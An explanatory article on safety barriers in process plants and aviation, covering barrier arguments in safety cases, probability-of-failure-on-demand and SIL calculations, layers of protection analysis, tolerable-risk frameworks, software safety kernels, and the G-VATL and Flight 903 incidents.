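# Safety barriers and safety arguments that rest on their reliability

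## What is a safety barrier, and how does it narrow a safety argument?

A safety barrier is a device, program, structure or procedure that prevents or limits harm from a dangerous failure elsewhere in a system. Examples include relief valves, firewalls, sprinklers and emergency shutdown systems. Chemical plants, oil platforms, nuclear reactors and railways depend on safety barriers, and some laws and technical standards require them. If a barrier reliably stops the failures of a complicated piece of equipment from causing harm, engineers can argue for using the equipment mainly by showing that the barrier is reliable, and they need to prove only limited claims about the equipment itself. This is called a barrier argument.

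### A heated vessel with a pressure trip

Suppose a chemical plant heats a liquid in a closed steel vessel. A computer controls the process. It reads temperatures, levels and flows, follows a different recipe for each product, and continually adjusts the heater to get the best yield. The software is large, several suppliers wrote parts of it, and the plant's engineers update it often. The plant also has a much simpler device, a pressure trip. Its only function is to cut power to the heater, by opening a relay, when its own sensor on the vessel detects pressure above a fixed limit. The liquid produces no heat of its own, so with the heater off, the pressure soon stops rising and begins to fall.

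In her lecture notes *Functional Safety*, Lundteigen (2026) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Here the hazard is hot liquid under pressure, which hurts nobody as long as the steel holds. If the controller leaves the heater on when it should switch it off, that is a dangerous failure, because it leads to harm unless something intervenes. A controller that crashes and switches the heater off has also failed, but the plant loses only a batch. When the pressure reaches the limit, the trip must act. Engineers call this a demand on the trip. An operator's slip or a blocked outlet could also cause a demand by driving the pressure up. The trip may also cut the heat when the pressure is normal, which is called a spurious action.

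The trip cuts the heat, which brings the vessel to a safe state, a condition in which the hazard cannot cause harm. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industry, defines the term only as the "state of the process when safety is achieved", as quoted in a Schneider Electric glossary. Engineers therefore have to work out what the safe state is for each plant and how to reach it. For this vessel, removing power is enough. *Control systems*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), contrasts such simple isolation with processes in which the protective system must keep doing something, such as injecting an inhibitor or supplying emergency cooling. A barrier of the second kind stops working if its power or other supplies fail.

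The controller is the contained part of this system, meaning the part whose dangerous failures the barrier is there to stop. Nothing has to enclose it physically. The protected part is whatever the barrier keeps from harm. Here, that means the people who work near the vessel, the buildings around it and the vessel itself. In IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, the vessel is the "equipment under control" and the controller is its control system. Lundteigen points out that a malfunction of the control system can itself trigger the safety system.

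### What counts as a barrier

The term "safety barrier" had no settled meaning when Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, reviewed how different industries used it. Norway's petroleum regulator already required oil companies to know which barriers they had and what each was for, but it had not clearly defined the term, and specialists disagreed about its meaning. Sklet defined safety barriers as physical or non-physical means "planned to prevent, control, or mitigate undesired events or accidents". His paper was the most cited of the 113 articles on the subject that Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2022) surveyed in *Barriers Involved in the Safety Management Systems*.

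A barrier is "planned" if at least one of its purposes is to reduce risk. A storage shed that happens to stand between the vessel and the road is therefore not a barrier, even if it could stop debris. "Non-physical" barriers include procedures and human actions, so an operator who must shut a valve when an alarm sounds can be a barrier or part of one.

Sklet also separates the barrier function from the barrier system. The function is what has to happen, and he recommends naming it with a verb and a noun, such as "close flow" or "stop engine". The system is whatever performs the function. For the vessel, the function is to cut the heat, and the system is the pressure sensor, the relay and the wiring between them. The distinction matters because a system can work exactly as built and still perform its function badly. Sklet's example is an emergency shutdown valve that is reliable, in the sense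 that it closes every time it is needed, but leaks inside, so some flow continues.

This definition could cover almost anything, so Sklet requires a barrier to have a direct and significant effect on the accident. Testing the gas detectors on a platform makes them more likely to work but does not itself stop an accident, so he classes it as a factor that influences risk. Hauge and Øien (2016), in *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry*, define barriers more narrowly, as measures that take effect after something has already gone wrong, either to regain control or to limit the consequences. One of their examples is similar to the vessel. They class the ordinary control system's detection and correction of high pressure as a control measure, while detection of "high-high" pressure, beyond the normal operating range, is part of a barrier. Their usage suits a barrier argument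 better than Sklet's because such an argument has to keep the barrier separate from the part it contains. If the controller's own pressure regulation counted as a barrier, the argument would again depend on the component that engineers could not vouch for.

Some barriers are preventive, such as the pressure trip, which prevents a rupture. Others are protective, meaning they reduce the harm from an accident, such as a deluge system that drenches the area with water after a release has caught fire. The label depends on which event one takes as the accident. Sklet notes that a shutdown system against overpressure is preventive with respect to a release of the contents, but protective with respect to the overpressure, which has already happened by the time the system acts.

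Barriers also differ in whether they have to act. A firewall is a passive barrier because it works just by being in place, without a signal. The trip is an active barrier. Active barriers generally have three stages: a sensor, a decision and an action. For the trip, these are the pressure gauge, the comparison with the limit and the opening of the relay. If any stage fails, the barrier fails, so an argument that the trip works has to cover all three.

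### The safety case

In many industries, engineers must write a safety case explaining why a system is safe enough to use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines this, following a British defence standard, as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The argument covers only that application and environment, so a safety case for the vessel with one liquid does not cover the same vessel with a liquid that reacts and makes its own heat.

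*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Rail, aviation, medicine and the car industry have since adopted them. Operators of licensed nuclear sites in Britain must produce a safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) tells inspectors to look for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence.

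Bishop and Bloomfield (1998), in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, describe a safety case in terms of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim states a property of the system, for example that the trip cuts the heat within two seconds. Evidence, such as the records of timed tests, supports the claim. The argument links the two, and it can be deterministic (a proof, or an exhaustive test of some logic), probabilistic (a failure rate estimated from trials) or qualitative (compliance with good practice). The evidence for one claim may itself be a claim with its own argument. A safety case can therefore have a short argument at the top and a long chain of subsidiary cases below, and the choice of the top argument determines which subsidiary cases are needed.

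### Two arguments for the vessel

One way to support the claim that overheating will not burst the vessel is a whole-system argument, which shows that every part of the controller behaves safely. The engineers would list each software function that can influence the heater and show that its specification never calls for dangerous heating. They would then show that the program follows the specification for every combination of inputs, including a broken thermometer, a restart halfway through a batch and a mistyped recipe. They would also have to show that the computer's hardware, operating system and network connections behave safely, because a fault in any of them could leave the heater on. After each software update, they would have to repeat at least part of the work. If they overlooked a single dangerous fault, the claim would be false, because without a trip on the vessel nothing else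 would prevent the rupture.

The barrier argument assumes that the controller will sometimes fail dangerously. Overheating can burst the vessel only by raising the pressure above the limit. When the pressure reaches the limit, the trip cuts the power, whatever the controller is doing, and the pressure falls. The argument holds whether a programming error, a damaged memory chip or a bad recipe caused the overheating.

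The safety argument still needs some claims about the controller. HSE's guidance covers control systems that do not count as safety-related but whose failures make the safety system act more often. Under the guidance, designers should consider how often and in what ways such a control system fails, and keep it independent of the safety system and separate from it. These claims are much weaker than the claim that the controller works correctly. The engineers can accept that the controller leaves the heater on every few years, provided that it does not do so every few days and cannot switch off the trip.

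The barrier argument for the vessel needs four premises:

1. The trip is reliable enough: its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not do its job when a demand occurs, is low enough for the number of demands it will face.
2. The trip covers the danger: every overheating failure that could burst the vessel produces a pressure rise that the trip can detect, early enough for cutting the heat to stop it.
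3. Each side meets its conditions: the controller causes no more demands, and no other kinds of demand, than the trip's designers assumed, and the steel withstands the pressure up to the limit and for the short time before it falls.
4. The trip and the controller do not fail together: no single event or mistake both drives the pressure up and disables the trip.

None of the four follows from the others. A trip that has never failed a test gives no protection if the controller opens the wrong valve and releases toxic vapour at normal pressure. Such a release is outside the trip's design basis, the range of conditions and failures it was designed to handle, so the plant needs another barrier or a separate argument for it. A trip can also be reliable on its own but fail when it is needed if it uses the same pressure sensor as the controller. If that sensor sticks at a low value, the controller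 will keep heating and the trip won't detect the rising pressure. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or mistake disables two things they had counted as separate.

### Why engineers prefer the barrier argument

The trip has one input, one threshold and one output. An engineer can draw its whole behaviour on a page and test it by raising the pressure and checking whether the relay opens. Nobody can do this for the controller, because its behaviour depends on long sequences of readings and commands, and there are far too many sequences to test. The barrier argument therefore rests on a component that engineers can examine thoroughly instead of one they understand poorly. In computer security terms, it shrinks the trusted base, the set of components on which the safety property depends.

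Engineers in industrial control took this difference seriously. According to Lundteigen, the logic in industrial safety systems before the 1980s consisted of simple electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists doubted that anyone should use them for safety. Specialists could follow a relay circuit by eye, but a software fault could stay hidden for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it. Software was also easy to change, and a change could introduce new faults. These objections were to software inside the barrier, but they apply at least as strongly to a safety argument that rests on the software of the whole process controller.

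Programmable safety systems came into use under standards such as IEC 61508, first published in 1998. They can report their own faults and handle larger plants than relays could. But a complicated barrier is harder to assess, which offsets part of the benefit of basing the safety argument on a barrier. Bishop and Bloomfield cite the computer-based protection system of the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada. Although this system was only the barrier protecting the reactor, assessing its software took around 50 person-years, probably more than writing it had taken. The assessment also delayed the start of the reactor, which cost many millions of dollars in lost income. They advise using a simple design, avoiding novelty and considering the cost of the safety case while the design is still open. HSE also favours simple technical solutions over complex ones.

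Another reason for the preference is that it makes the controller easier to update. If the trip is truly separate, the plant can install new control software without proving all of it safe again. It only has to check that the new version stays within the limited claims, meaning it does not cause many more demands, fail in a new way that the trip cannot detect, or gain any means of altering the trip. Bishop and Bloomfield list this kind of partitioning, which separates critical functions from the rest, among the design features that can support a safety case. They also list the assumption it depends on, that the segregated functions cannot affect each other.

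That assumption and the four premises all need evidence. A drawing that separates the controller from the trip does not show that the two share no power supply, maintenance crew or design error. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects experiment or analysis to validate the performance that a safety case assumes. Bishop and Bloomfield remark that safety cases quite often contain plausible but unverified assumptions about components when the system enters service. The system may then receive conditional acceptance, with the doubtful points monitored during operation. For the vessel, the plant would log every demand on the trip and compare the count with the number the engineers had assumed for the controller.

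## How reliable does the barrier have to be?

A barrier is reliable enough if the accidents it fails to stop are rarer than some tolerable frequency. To calculate the required probability of failure on demand (PFD), engineers need to know that frequency and how often the barrier will have to act.

### From demands to accidents

Suppose the pressure in the heated vessel reaches the trip's limit *d* times a year on average, from all causes. Over *T* years the trip faces about *d* × *T* demands. It fails on a fraction of them equal to its PFD, and each time it fails the pressure keeps rising until the vessel bursts. The number of ruptures in *T* years is therefore about *d* × *T* × PFD. Dividing by *T* gives the yearly frequency:

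accident frequency = demand rate × PFD

Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reproduces a text in which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes IEC 61508, gives the same relation. The IEC says this relation holds only if the barrier is adequately independent of the equipment and control system that cause the demands. Otherwise the trip fails more often when needed than its average PFD indicates, and the formula gives an answer that is too low.

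Turned round, the formula gives the PFD that the barrier needs:

required PFD = tolerable accident frequency ÷ demand rate

Suppose the vessel's trip faces one demand every five years (0.2 a year), and one rupture in 10,000 years (0.0001 a year) is tolerable. The trip's PFD can then be at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005, or one failure in 2,000 demands. Without the trip, the vessel would rupture about every five years, so the trip has to make ruptures at least 2,000 times rarer. Engineers call this number, 1 ÷ PFD, the risk reduction factor.

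"One rupture in 10,000 years" is a rate, not a prediction that the vessel will last that long. A company running 1,000 such vessels would expect about one rupture every ten years.

Now suppose a software update makes the controller worse, and demands on the trip rise from 0.2 to 0.8 a year. The trip still has a PFD of 0.0005, but the rupture frequency becomes 0.8 × 0.0005 = 0.0004 a year, or one in 2,500 years. Ruptures are four times as frequent, and no test of the trip would reveal the increase because the trip hasn't changed. To get back to the target, the plant must either repair the controller or install a trip with a PFD of 0.000125, which fails on one demand in 8,000.

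The plant's log of demands would show the higher demand rate, with about eight entries in ten years instead of two, long before anyone could learn anything from counting ruptures.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level covers a tenfold range of PFD. For functions that must act often or all the time, the standard instead uses the average number of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) reproduces the ranges below from IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industry.

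| Level | PFD | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The vessel's trip, with a required PFD of 0.0005, needs SIL 3. When the controller gets worse, the required PFD drops to 0.000125, which is four times as strict but still in the SIL 3 range. The level alone is therefore too coarse for a safety argument. A trip with a PFD of 0.0009 also qualifies as SIL 3, but at 0.2 demands a year it would allow a rupture about every 5,600 years and miss the target. The specification has to state the required PFD as well as the level.

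A level also brings requirements beyond the PFD. Under IEC 61511, a SIL 3 function must keep working after any single hardware fault. To reach SIL 3, the plant would therefore have to add a second sensor and a second relay to the trip, even if the calculated PFD with one of each were low enough. A strict target makes the barrier more complex.

These ranges come from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still current. A third edition should appear in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

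### When demands are frequent

IEC 61508 distinguishes low-demand operation, in which the barrier is needed at most once a year, from high-demand operation, in which it is needed more often. In continuous operation, the barrier keeps the process safe as part of normal running, so there are no separate demands. Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* notes that the process industries mostly use low-demand operation, while the standards for machinery and cars cover only high-demand and continuous operation.

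The standard changes its measure because the simple formula no longer holds when demands are frequent. Suppose the trip's relay contacts weld shut once in 1,000 years on average, and the plant tests the trip once a year. A welded relay goes unnoticed until the next test, so the trip stays broken for half a year on average. It is therefore out of action for 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 of the time, which is the PFD in the example.

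If the controller caused 100 demands a year, the formula would give 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05 ruptures a year, or one every 20 years. That is too high, because the relay welds shut only once in 1,000 years. When it does, the next demand comes within days and bursts the vessel, leaving nothing for the broken trip to protect. Each trip failure can therefore cause at most one rupture, so ruptures cannot be more frequent than trip failures.

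Analog Devices gives an equation, named after Henley and Kumamoto, that covers both cases:

accident frequency = PFH × (1 − e^(−demand rate × test interval ÷ 2))

When demands are rare compared with tests, the bracket is close to demand rate × test interval ÷ 2, and the equation reduces to demand rate × PFD. When demands are frequent, the bracket approaches 1, and the accident frequency approaches the barrier's own failure rate. For the vessel's trip, with a failure rate of 0.001 a year and a yearly test, the two formulas give:

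| Demands per year | Ruptures per year, simple formula | Ruptures per year, Henley–Kumamoto |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00010 | 0.000095 |
| 0.8 | 0.00040 | 0.00033 |
| 10 | 0.0050 | 0.00099 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.0010 |

At low demand the simple formula is slightly pessimistic, which does no harm. At 100 demands a year it is wrong by a factor of 50. At such high demand the exact demand rate hardly matters, and the plant can meet its target only if the trip fails dangerously at most 0.0001 times a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour. The standard therefore sets the requirement for such functions as a failure rate.

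The ceiling on accident frequency exists because a welded relay stays welded. A program in the barrier might instead misread one pressure pattern in every 2,000 and handle the rest correctly, so that each new demand brings a fresh chance of failure. If the plant also repairs the damage and carries on after each accident, the accident frequency keeps rising in proportion to the demand rate. A safety argument that relies on the ceiling therefore needs evidence that the barrier's failures persist.

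The border at one demand a year is partly a convention. Analog Devices points out that the two scales agree when there is one demand in 10,000 hours, which is a little over a year. Close to the border, the choice of scale can change the required level. Lundteigen and colleagues work through the example of a flare system on a process plant, where a valve must open to let gas out of a drum when the pressure gets too high. The valve faces at least two demands a year, and IEC 61511 allows engineers to use either scale here but gives no guidance on which to choose. At two demands a year, the valve function needs a PFD of 0.005, which is SIL 2. Multiplying that PFD by the two demands a year gives a permitted failure frequency of 0.01 a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is only SIL 1 on the hourly scale.

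The choice also affects how often the plant has to test the valve. Using typical failure rates for the sensor, logic and valve, Lundteigen and colleagues calculate that meeting the PFD target takes 3.6 tests a year at two demands a year, and about 36 at twenty demands. If the tolerable frequency were ten times lower, twenty demands a year would require 359 tests, or about one a day. They consider that unrealistic, partly because so much testing would wear out the equipment, and suggest counting successful responses to real demands as tests. As a simpler remedy, *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* recommends one general expression for the PFD or the accident rate across low and high demand, with failures per hour kept mainly for continuous operation.

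### Sharing the work between several barriers

A plant that cannot get a PFD of 0.0005 from one device can use two less reliable ones. Suppose the vessel has a trip with a PFD of 0.02 and a spring-loaded relief valve with a PFD of 0.025. The valve opens at a slightly higher pressure than the trip and vents the vessel to a safe place. The trip gets 0.2 demands a year and fails on one in 50 of them, so the relief valve has to act 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 times a year, or once in 250 years. The valve fails on one in 40 of those occasions, so the vessel ruptures 0.004 × 0.025 = 0.0001 times a year, which meets its target of one rupture in 10,000 years.

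The combined PFD is 0.02 × 0.025 = 0.0005, the same as for the single SIL 3 trip. But the trip now needs only SIL 1, for which one sensor and one relay are enough. The multiplication is valid only if the two barriers are independent, meaning that the relief valve is no more likely to be stuck when the trip has failed than at any other time.

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) applies this multiplication to a whole accident scenario. HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), written after the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, sets out the method for a storage tank that overflows. The team first describes the harm and lists every event that could start it, such as a stuck level gauge or an operator who sends fuel to the wrong tank. Then, for each starting event, the team multiplies:

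- the frequency of the starting event;
- the probability of any condition that must hold for the event to matter, for instance that someone is filling the tank at the time;
- the PFD of each barrier that could stop this particular event;
- the probability of each later step towards the harm, such as the fuel vapour igniting or a person being nearby.

The team adds up the results for all the starting events to estimate the frequency of the harm, then compares it with the tolerable frequency. If the estimated frequency is too high, the gap between the two determines the PFD that an additional barrier must have. The simplest form of the method uses numbers rounded to the nearest power of ten, and HSE treats this form as a way to screen for scenarios that need closer study.

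A barrier can be included in the multiplication only if it can prevent the harm by itself, is independent of the starting event and the other barriers, and can continue to be checked. A high-level alarm on a tank does not meet the first condition alone, so HSE counts it only together with the response to it. There are also limits on the starting frequencies. Engineers may not claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than about once in 11 years, however good its record.

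In early studies of tank overfilling, HSE found several mistakes that make the calculated risk too low. Some teams had overlooked starting events, so they probably underestimated the demands on the barriers. Others were too optimistic about human error, counted the benefit of the same operator more than once, or ignored common-cause failures. Because the method multiplies small numbers, one unjustified factor of 0.1 makes the whole plant look ten times safer. HSE therefore asks teams to vary their assumptions and see how much the result changes.

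### Who sets the tolerable frequency

The target in the vessel example, one rupture in 10,000 years, is a judgement rather than an engineering result. Somebody has to decide how much risk to the workers and neighbours is acceptable in return for what the plant produces. In Britain the company running the plant proposes the figure and defends it to the regulator, within a national framework.

That framework began with nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the authorities publish guidance on tolerable risk, and HSE issued a first version in 1988. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* later extended the approach to other industries after a public consultation. It divides risks into three regions. Companies normally may not run an unacceptable risk. They may run a tolerable risk only after reducing it as far as is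 reasonably practicable. A broadly acceptable risk usually needs no further reduction, though the company must keep it at that level.

HSE's guidance for fuel depots gives numerical limits for these regions for a single accident scenario. The risk of an accident that kills one person is broadly acceptable below 1 in 100,000 a year, and tolerable between that and 1 in 10,000 a year if the company has done what is reasonably practicable. The risk of an accident that kills between 11 and 50 people is broadly acceptable only below 1 in 10 million a year.

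If a rupture of the heated vessel would always kill one worker, the target of 1 in 10,000 a year is at the top of the tolerable region. The plant would still have to install any further protection that was reasonably practicable, even after meeting the target. If the worker is near the vessel only a tenth of the time, the frequency of a death falls to 1 in 100,000 a year, on the edge of the broadly acceptable region.

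Some limits apply to a whole site. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year, counting everything that one company runs in one place. A vessel that could kill 50 people and bursts once in 10,000 years would account for half of that limit. Ten such vessels would reach five times the limit, even if each met its own target. Another mistake HSE found in the overfilling studies was applying a target meant for all the hazards on a site to a single hazard.

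### When nobody can agree on a target

For a severe enough accident, the required PFD can be lower than anyone may claim for a single barrier. Suppose the plant could tolerate the vessel's rupture only once in 100 million years. At 0.2 demands a year, the required PFD is 0.00000005, which is 200 times lower than the bottom of the SIL 4 range, the lowest PFD that can be claimed for one function under IEC 61508. Two barriers with PFDs of 0.0001 and 0.0005 would meet the requirement if they failed independently. But a single shared cause that disabled both on one demand in a million would make ruptures about 20 times more frequent than the target. When the target is this strict, it is often more convincing to reduce the harm itself, for example by keeping less liquid in the vessel or moving people away from it.

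Other harms have no agreed number to put into the formula. In 2009 Britain had no national criterion for when the risk of an accident with many deaths becomes broadly acceptable, and its published figures for environmental damage had a lower standing than those for human safety. Counting deaths also leaves out some of what people object to. HSE includes public outcry and loss of confidence in the regulator among the concerns that are hard to express as numbers. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* mentions public reaction to threats that people do not understand, with genetically modified organisms as its example, and applies the three regions even to risks that nobody can quantify. For those risks, the regions can guide a judgement but cannot be used to calculate a PFD.

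The response to Buncefield shows how a regulator can apply a target when the harm is uncertain. In 2009 investigators could not fully explain why the vapour cloud had exploded instead of burning as a flash fire. HSE applied the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventive action. It told companies to assume that a cloud ignited in calm, stable weather would always explode, although it accepted that the true probability might be much lower and possibly zero. Companies also had to assume that the explosion would kill everyone within 250 metres of the tank who was not in a specially protected building. With both probabilities set to 1, uncertainty about the explosion could not make a depot look safer, and companies had to achieve more of the risk reduction through fewer overflows and better barriers.

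HSE could choose pessimistic values because an explosion had shown roughly how far the damage might reach. Where nobody can put an upper limit on the harm, there is no worst case to use. Engineers can still calculate the frequency of accidents as demand rate × PFD, if they can estimate both numbers, but they cannot determine from this calculation whether that frequency is low enough.

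## What must be shown about the barrier besides its reliability?

A barrier's PFD measures how often it fails at the job its designers gave it, not whether that job is enough to prevent the harm. The heated vessel's trip could open its relay on 1,999 demands out of 2,000, and the vessel could still burst because somebody had connected a second heater to a different power supply, or had switched the trip off for a test and forgotten to switch it back on. A safety case must therefore support further claims about the barrier, each with its own kind of evidence.

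### Every dangerous path passes through the barrier

Opening the trip's relay must cut off all heat to the liquid. To check this, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the burst vessel and branches into the combinations of failures that could cause it, and mark the branches that the trip interrupts. Then they compare the diagram with the plant by tracing the cables and opening the relay to see whether anything still warms the liquid. The trip may not interrupt every branch. For example, if a pump keeps filling the vessel while residue blocks the outlet, the pressure rises even with the heater off, so the plant needs a different barrier for that case.

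When the barrier is a program, the claim can take a mathematical form. Security engineers often build systems around a security kernel, a small program that controls all access to protected data. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether a kernel could enforce safety in the same way. He concluded that it can rigorously guarantee the absence of certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it must not. The guarantee does not cover faults of omission, in which a system fails to do something it should.

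Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, sets out two conditions for a kernel of Rushby's kind. The kernel must control every variable that the safety rule mentions, and nothing that the software outside the kernel does may make the rule false. Rushby wrote the second condition as a formula:

for every α in op\*, P(α)

Here P is the safety rule, op is the set of operations that software inside or outside the kernel can perform, and op\* is the set of all sequences of those operations. The formula means that P holds after any sequence, including one that a programming error or an attacker produces. Once engineers have proved the formula, they can rely on P without evidence that the rest of the software works correctly.

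Ammann applied the idea to traffic lights, whose controllers could contain more than 10 megabytes of source code. One of his rules is that, for any two conflicting directions, at least one light is red. The kernel keeps a record of the lights and blocks any command that would break the rule. But a short circuit can turn on green lights in conflicting directions even when every command was safe, because the kernel controls only the commands. Traffic lights already had a separate hardware unit that detects conflicting signals, whatever their cause, and puts the junction into a safe flashing mode.

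Ammann wanted to keep both the hardware unit and a kernel inside the controller. The hardware unit applied one crude timing rule everywhere, accepting any changeover delay longer than 2.6 seconds. If a traffic engineer had specified six seconds for a particular direction and a fault cut this to five, the hardware unit would accept the shorter delay, but the kernel, which has the figures for that junction, would reject it. The kernel could also record the blocked command as a software defect, while the hardware unit could not distinguish a software defect from a short circuit.

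The formula also shows the limits of a kernel. A junction where every light stays red forever satisfies Ammann's rule. A kernel that only blocks commands can never make the controller turn a light green, and Ammann notes that an interruption of service is itself a safety concern. The vessel's trip can do a little more, because it has its own sensor and can guarantee that the heat goes off without waiting for a request. But it cannot make the controller start a cooling pump, so if the vessel needed cooling to be safe, the trip would have to run the pump itself.

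Knight and Wika's *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies* (1994) described how they were trying out a safety kernel on two real applications. One was an experimental device for brain surgery, which moves a small magnet through the brain with six superconducting electromagnets while X-ray cameras track it. The other was the University of Virginia's research reactor. They wrote 42 safety rules for the surgical device and 43 for the reactor. For example, the currents in the surgical device's coils must go to zero if the magnet moves faster than 2 millimetres a second, and the reactor's control rods must not withdraw faster than 1.5 millimetres a second.

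The rules for both machines fell into the same 12 classes and differed mostly in their details. Knight and Wika had their kernel enforce only the six classes closest to the physical devices, because the devices are what cause an accident. Enforcing the other six, which included rules about configuration data and about information for the operator, would have brought less benefit and made the kernel more expensive, slower and harder to check. Those six classes therefore still needed some other safeguard.

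The limit that Rushby described applies to one reactor rule, which requires the software to adjust the regulating rod at least once a second. A kernel with a clock could detect a missed adjustment and shut the reactor down, but it could not make the adjustment without taking over the control program's work.

Wika and Knight (1994) report in *A Safety Kernel Architecture* that their work on the surgical device also taught them that the kernel would have to run alongside much software that was unreliable or of unknown quality. In his 1995 dissertation, *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*, Wika concluded that a kernel could enforce the rules tied directly to the devices despite certain component failures. He also showed that a translator could generate the kernel's code from a written specification of the rules. This removes one source of programming errors but makes it critical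 that the specification is correct. If somebody enters a limit of 20 millimetres a second instead of 2, the kernel will reliably enforce the wrong limit.

### What the barrier measures identifies the danger

The trip measures pressure at one point, so it works only if dangerous heating affects the reading there. If residue clogs the narrow pipe between the vessel and the gauge, the reading stays normal while the pressure in the vessel climbs. To support the claim that the sensor will detect dangerous heating, engineers go through the fault tree and work out what the sensor would read in each case, then confirm the important cases by experiment with the real liquid.

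Testing a barrier against its own specification cannot find errors in the specification. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, say that a subsystem's critical properties should generally come straight from the safety case for the whole system, because the detailed requirements for subsystems are often wrong. In two aircraft incidents, the equipment worked as specified, but the specification was faulty.

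On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 registered G-VATL was flying from Hong Kong to London. Two computers, one in command and one on standby, automatically moved fuel into the inner wing tanks that fed the engines. About three hours after take-off, the transfers stopped. Some eight hours later, over the Netherlands, one engine ran out of fuel and a second began to lose power, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew had received no warning. They opened the valves connecting the tanks, recovered the second engine and landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines.

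*Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007*, from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (Barnett, 2007), found that the fuel computer in command had probably lost both its outputs to the valves and its data links to the warning system. A separate unit generated a signal when the fuel in an inner tank fell to a set level, which was between 704 and 840 kilograms for the tank that ran dry. This signal correctly identified the danger, but the warning computer was programmed to ignore it unless both fuel computers had failed, and it still detected at least one of them as working.

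The backup therefore depended on the status of the equipment it backed up. It could help only if the fuel computers failed in a way that the warning computer recognised, and they did not fail in such a way. A more reliable level signal would not have changed the outcome. The investigators recommended that the signal should trigger a warning whatever the condition of the other fuel systems. EASA (2006), the European aviation regulator, likewise attributed the loss of warnings and transfers to a computer problem that the system had not announced. Barnett also found that European rules required large helicopters to have a low-fuel warning independent of the normal fuel gauges, but did not specifically require large aeroplanes to have any low-fuel warning.

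In the other incident, a barrier acted when it should have done nothing. On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled near West Palm Beach, Florida. It rolled steeply to both sides and fell more than 3,000 feet, and one passenger suffered serious injuries. During the upset, the pilots' main electronic displays went blank for two to three seconds. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

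The displays on Flight 903 had a safeguard against faulty sensors. If a measurement changed implausibly fast, the display computers reset and tested themselves so that the pilots would not see false data. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that a roll rate above 40 degrees a second would trigger a reset. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast, so the computers treated correct readings as errors and left the pilots with only their standby instruments for attitude, airspeed and altitude.

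NTSB (1997) attributed the upset to the crew's failure to maintain airspeed and then to recover properly from the stall, not to the blank displays. The safeguard was flawed because a fast roll could mean either a broken sensor or an aircraft out of control, and its rule did not distinguish between them. Because a real upset triggered the reset, the displays were most likely to go blank when the pilots most needed them. The average rate of spurious resets over all flights would have looked very low. According to Airbus, nobody had reported a reset during an upset before.

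### The barrier detects, decides and acts in time

Between the moment when the pressure reaches the trip's limit and the moment when it stops rising, the sensor has to respond, the relay has to open and the heater has to cool. The pressure limit must leave room for all of this:

highest safe limit = pressure the vessel withstands − (rate of pressure rise × response time) − rise after the heat is off

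Suppose the steel withstands 12 bar, the pressure can rise by 0.2 bar a second, and the trip takes two seconds to cut the power. The heating element, still hot, then adds another 0.6 bar. The limit can be at most 12 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 11 bar. If the plant's recipes need pressures up to 10.5 bar, a limit between 10.5 and 11 bar protects the steel without interrupting production.

Now the plant installs a heater twice as powerful, which doubles both the rate of rise and the rise after the power goes off. The limit can now be at most 12 − 0.8 − 1.2 = 10 bar, which is below the pressure the recipes need. The old trip would still pass all its tests, but to keep the same recipes and vessel, the plant would need a trip that acts in less than 0.75 seconds.

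The evidence for this claim is a timed test of the whole chain, from a change in pressure to the loss of heat, under the worst conditions the barrier has to handle. A test of the relay alone omits the sensor's delay and the heat remaining in the element.

Flight 903 also illustrates why a limit that becomes stricter as an aircraft accelerates has to take effect as fast as the aircraft can accelerate. The A300's rudder may travel 30 degrees at 165 knots or less, but only 9.3 degrees at 250 knots. According to NTSB's *Previous Safety Recommendations Related to the Circumstances of the Flight 903 Accident*, the rudder exceeded its designed limits because the airspeed increased rapidly while the pilot was apparently pressing hard on the pedal.

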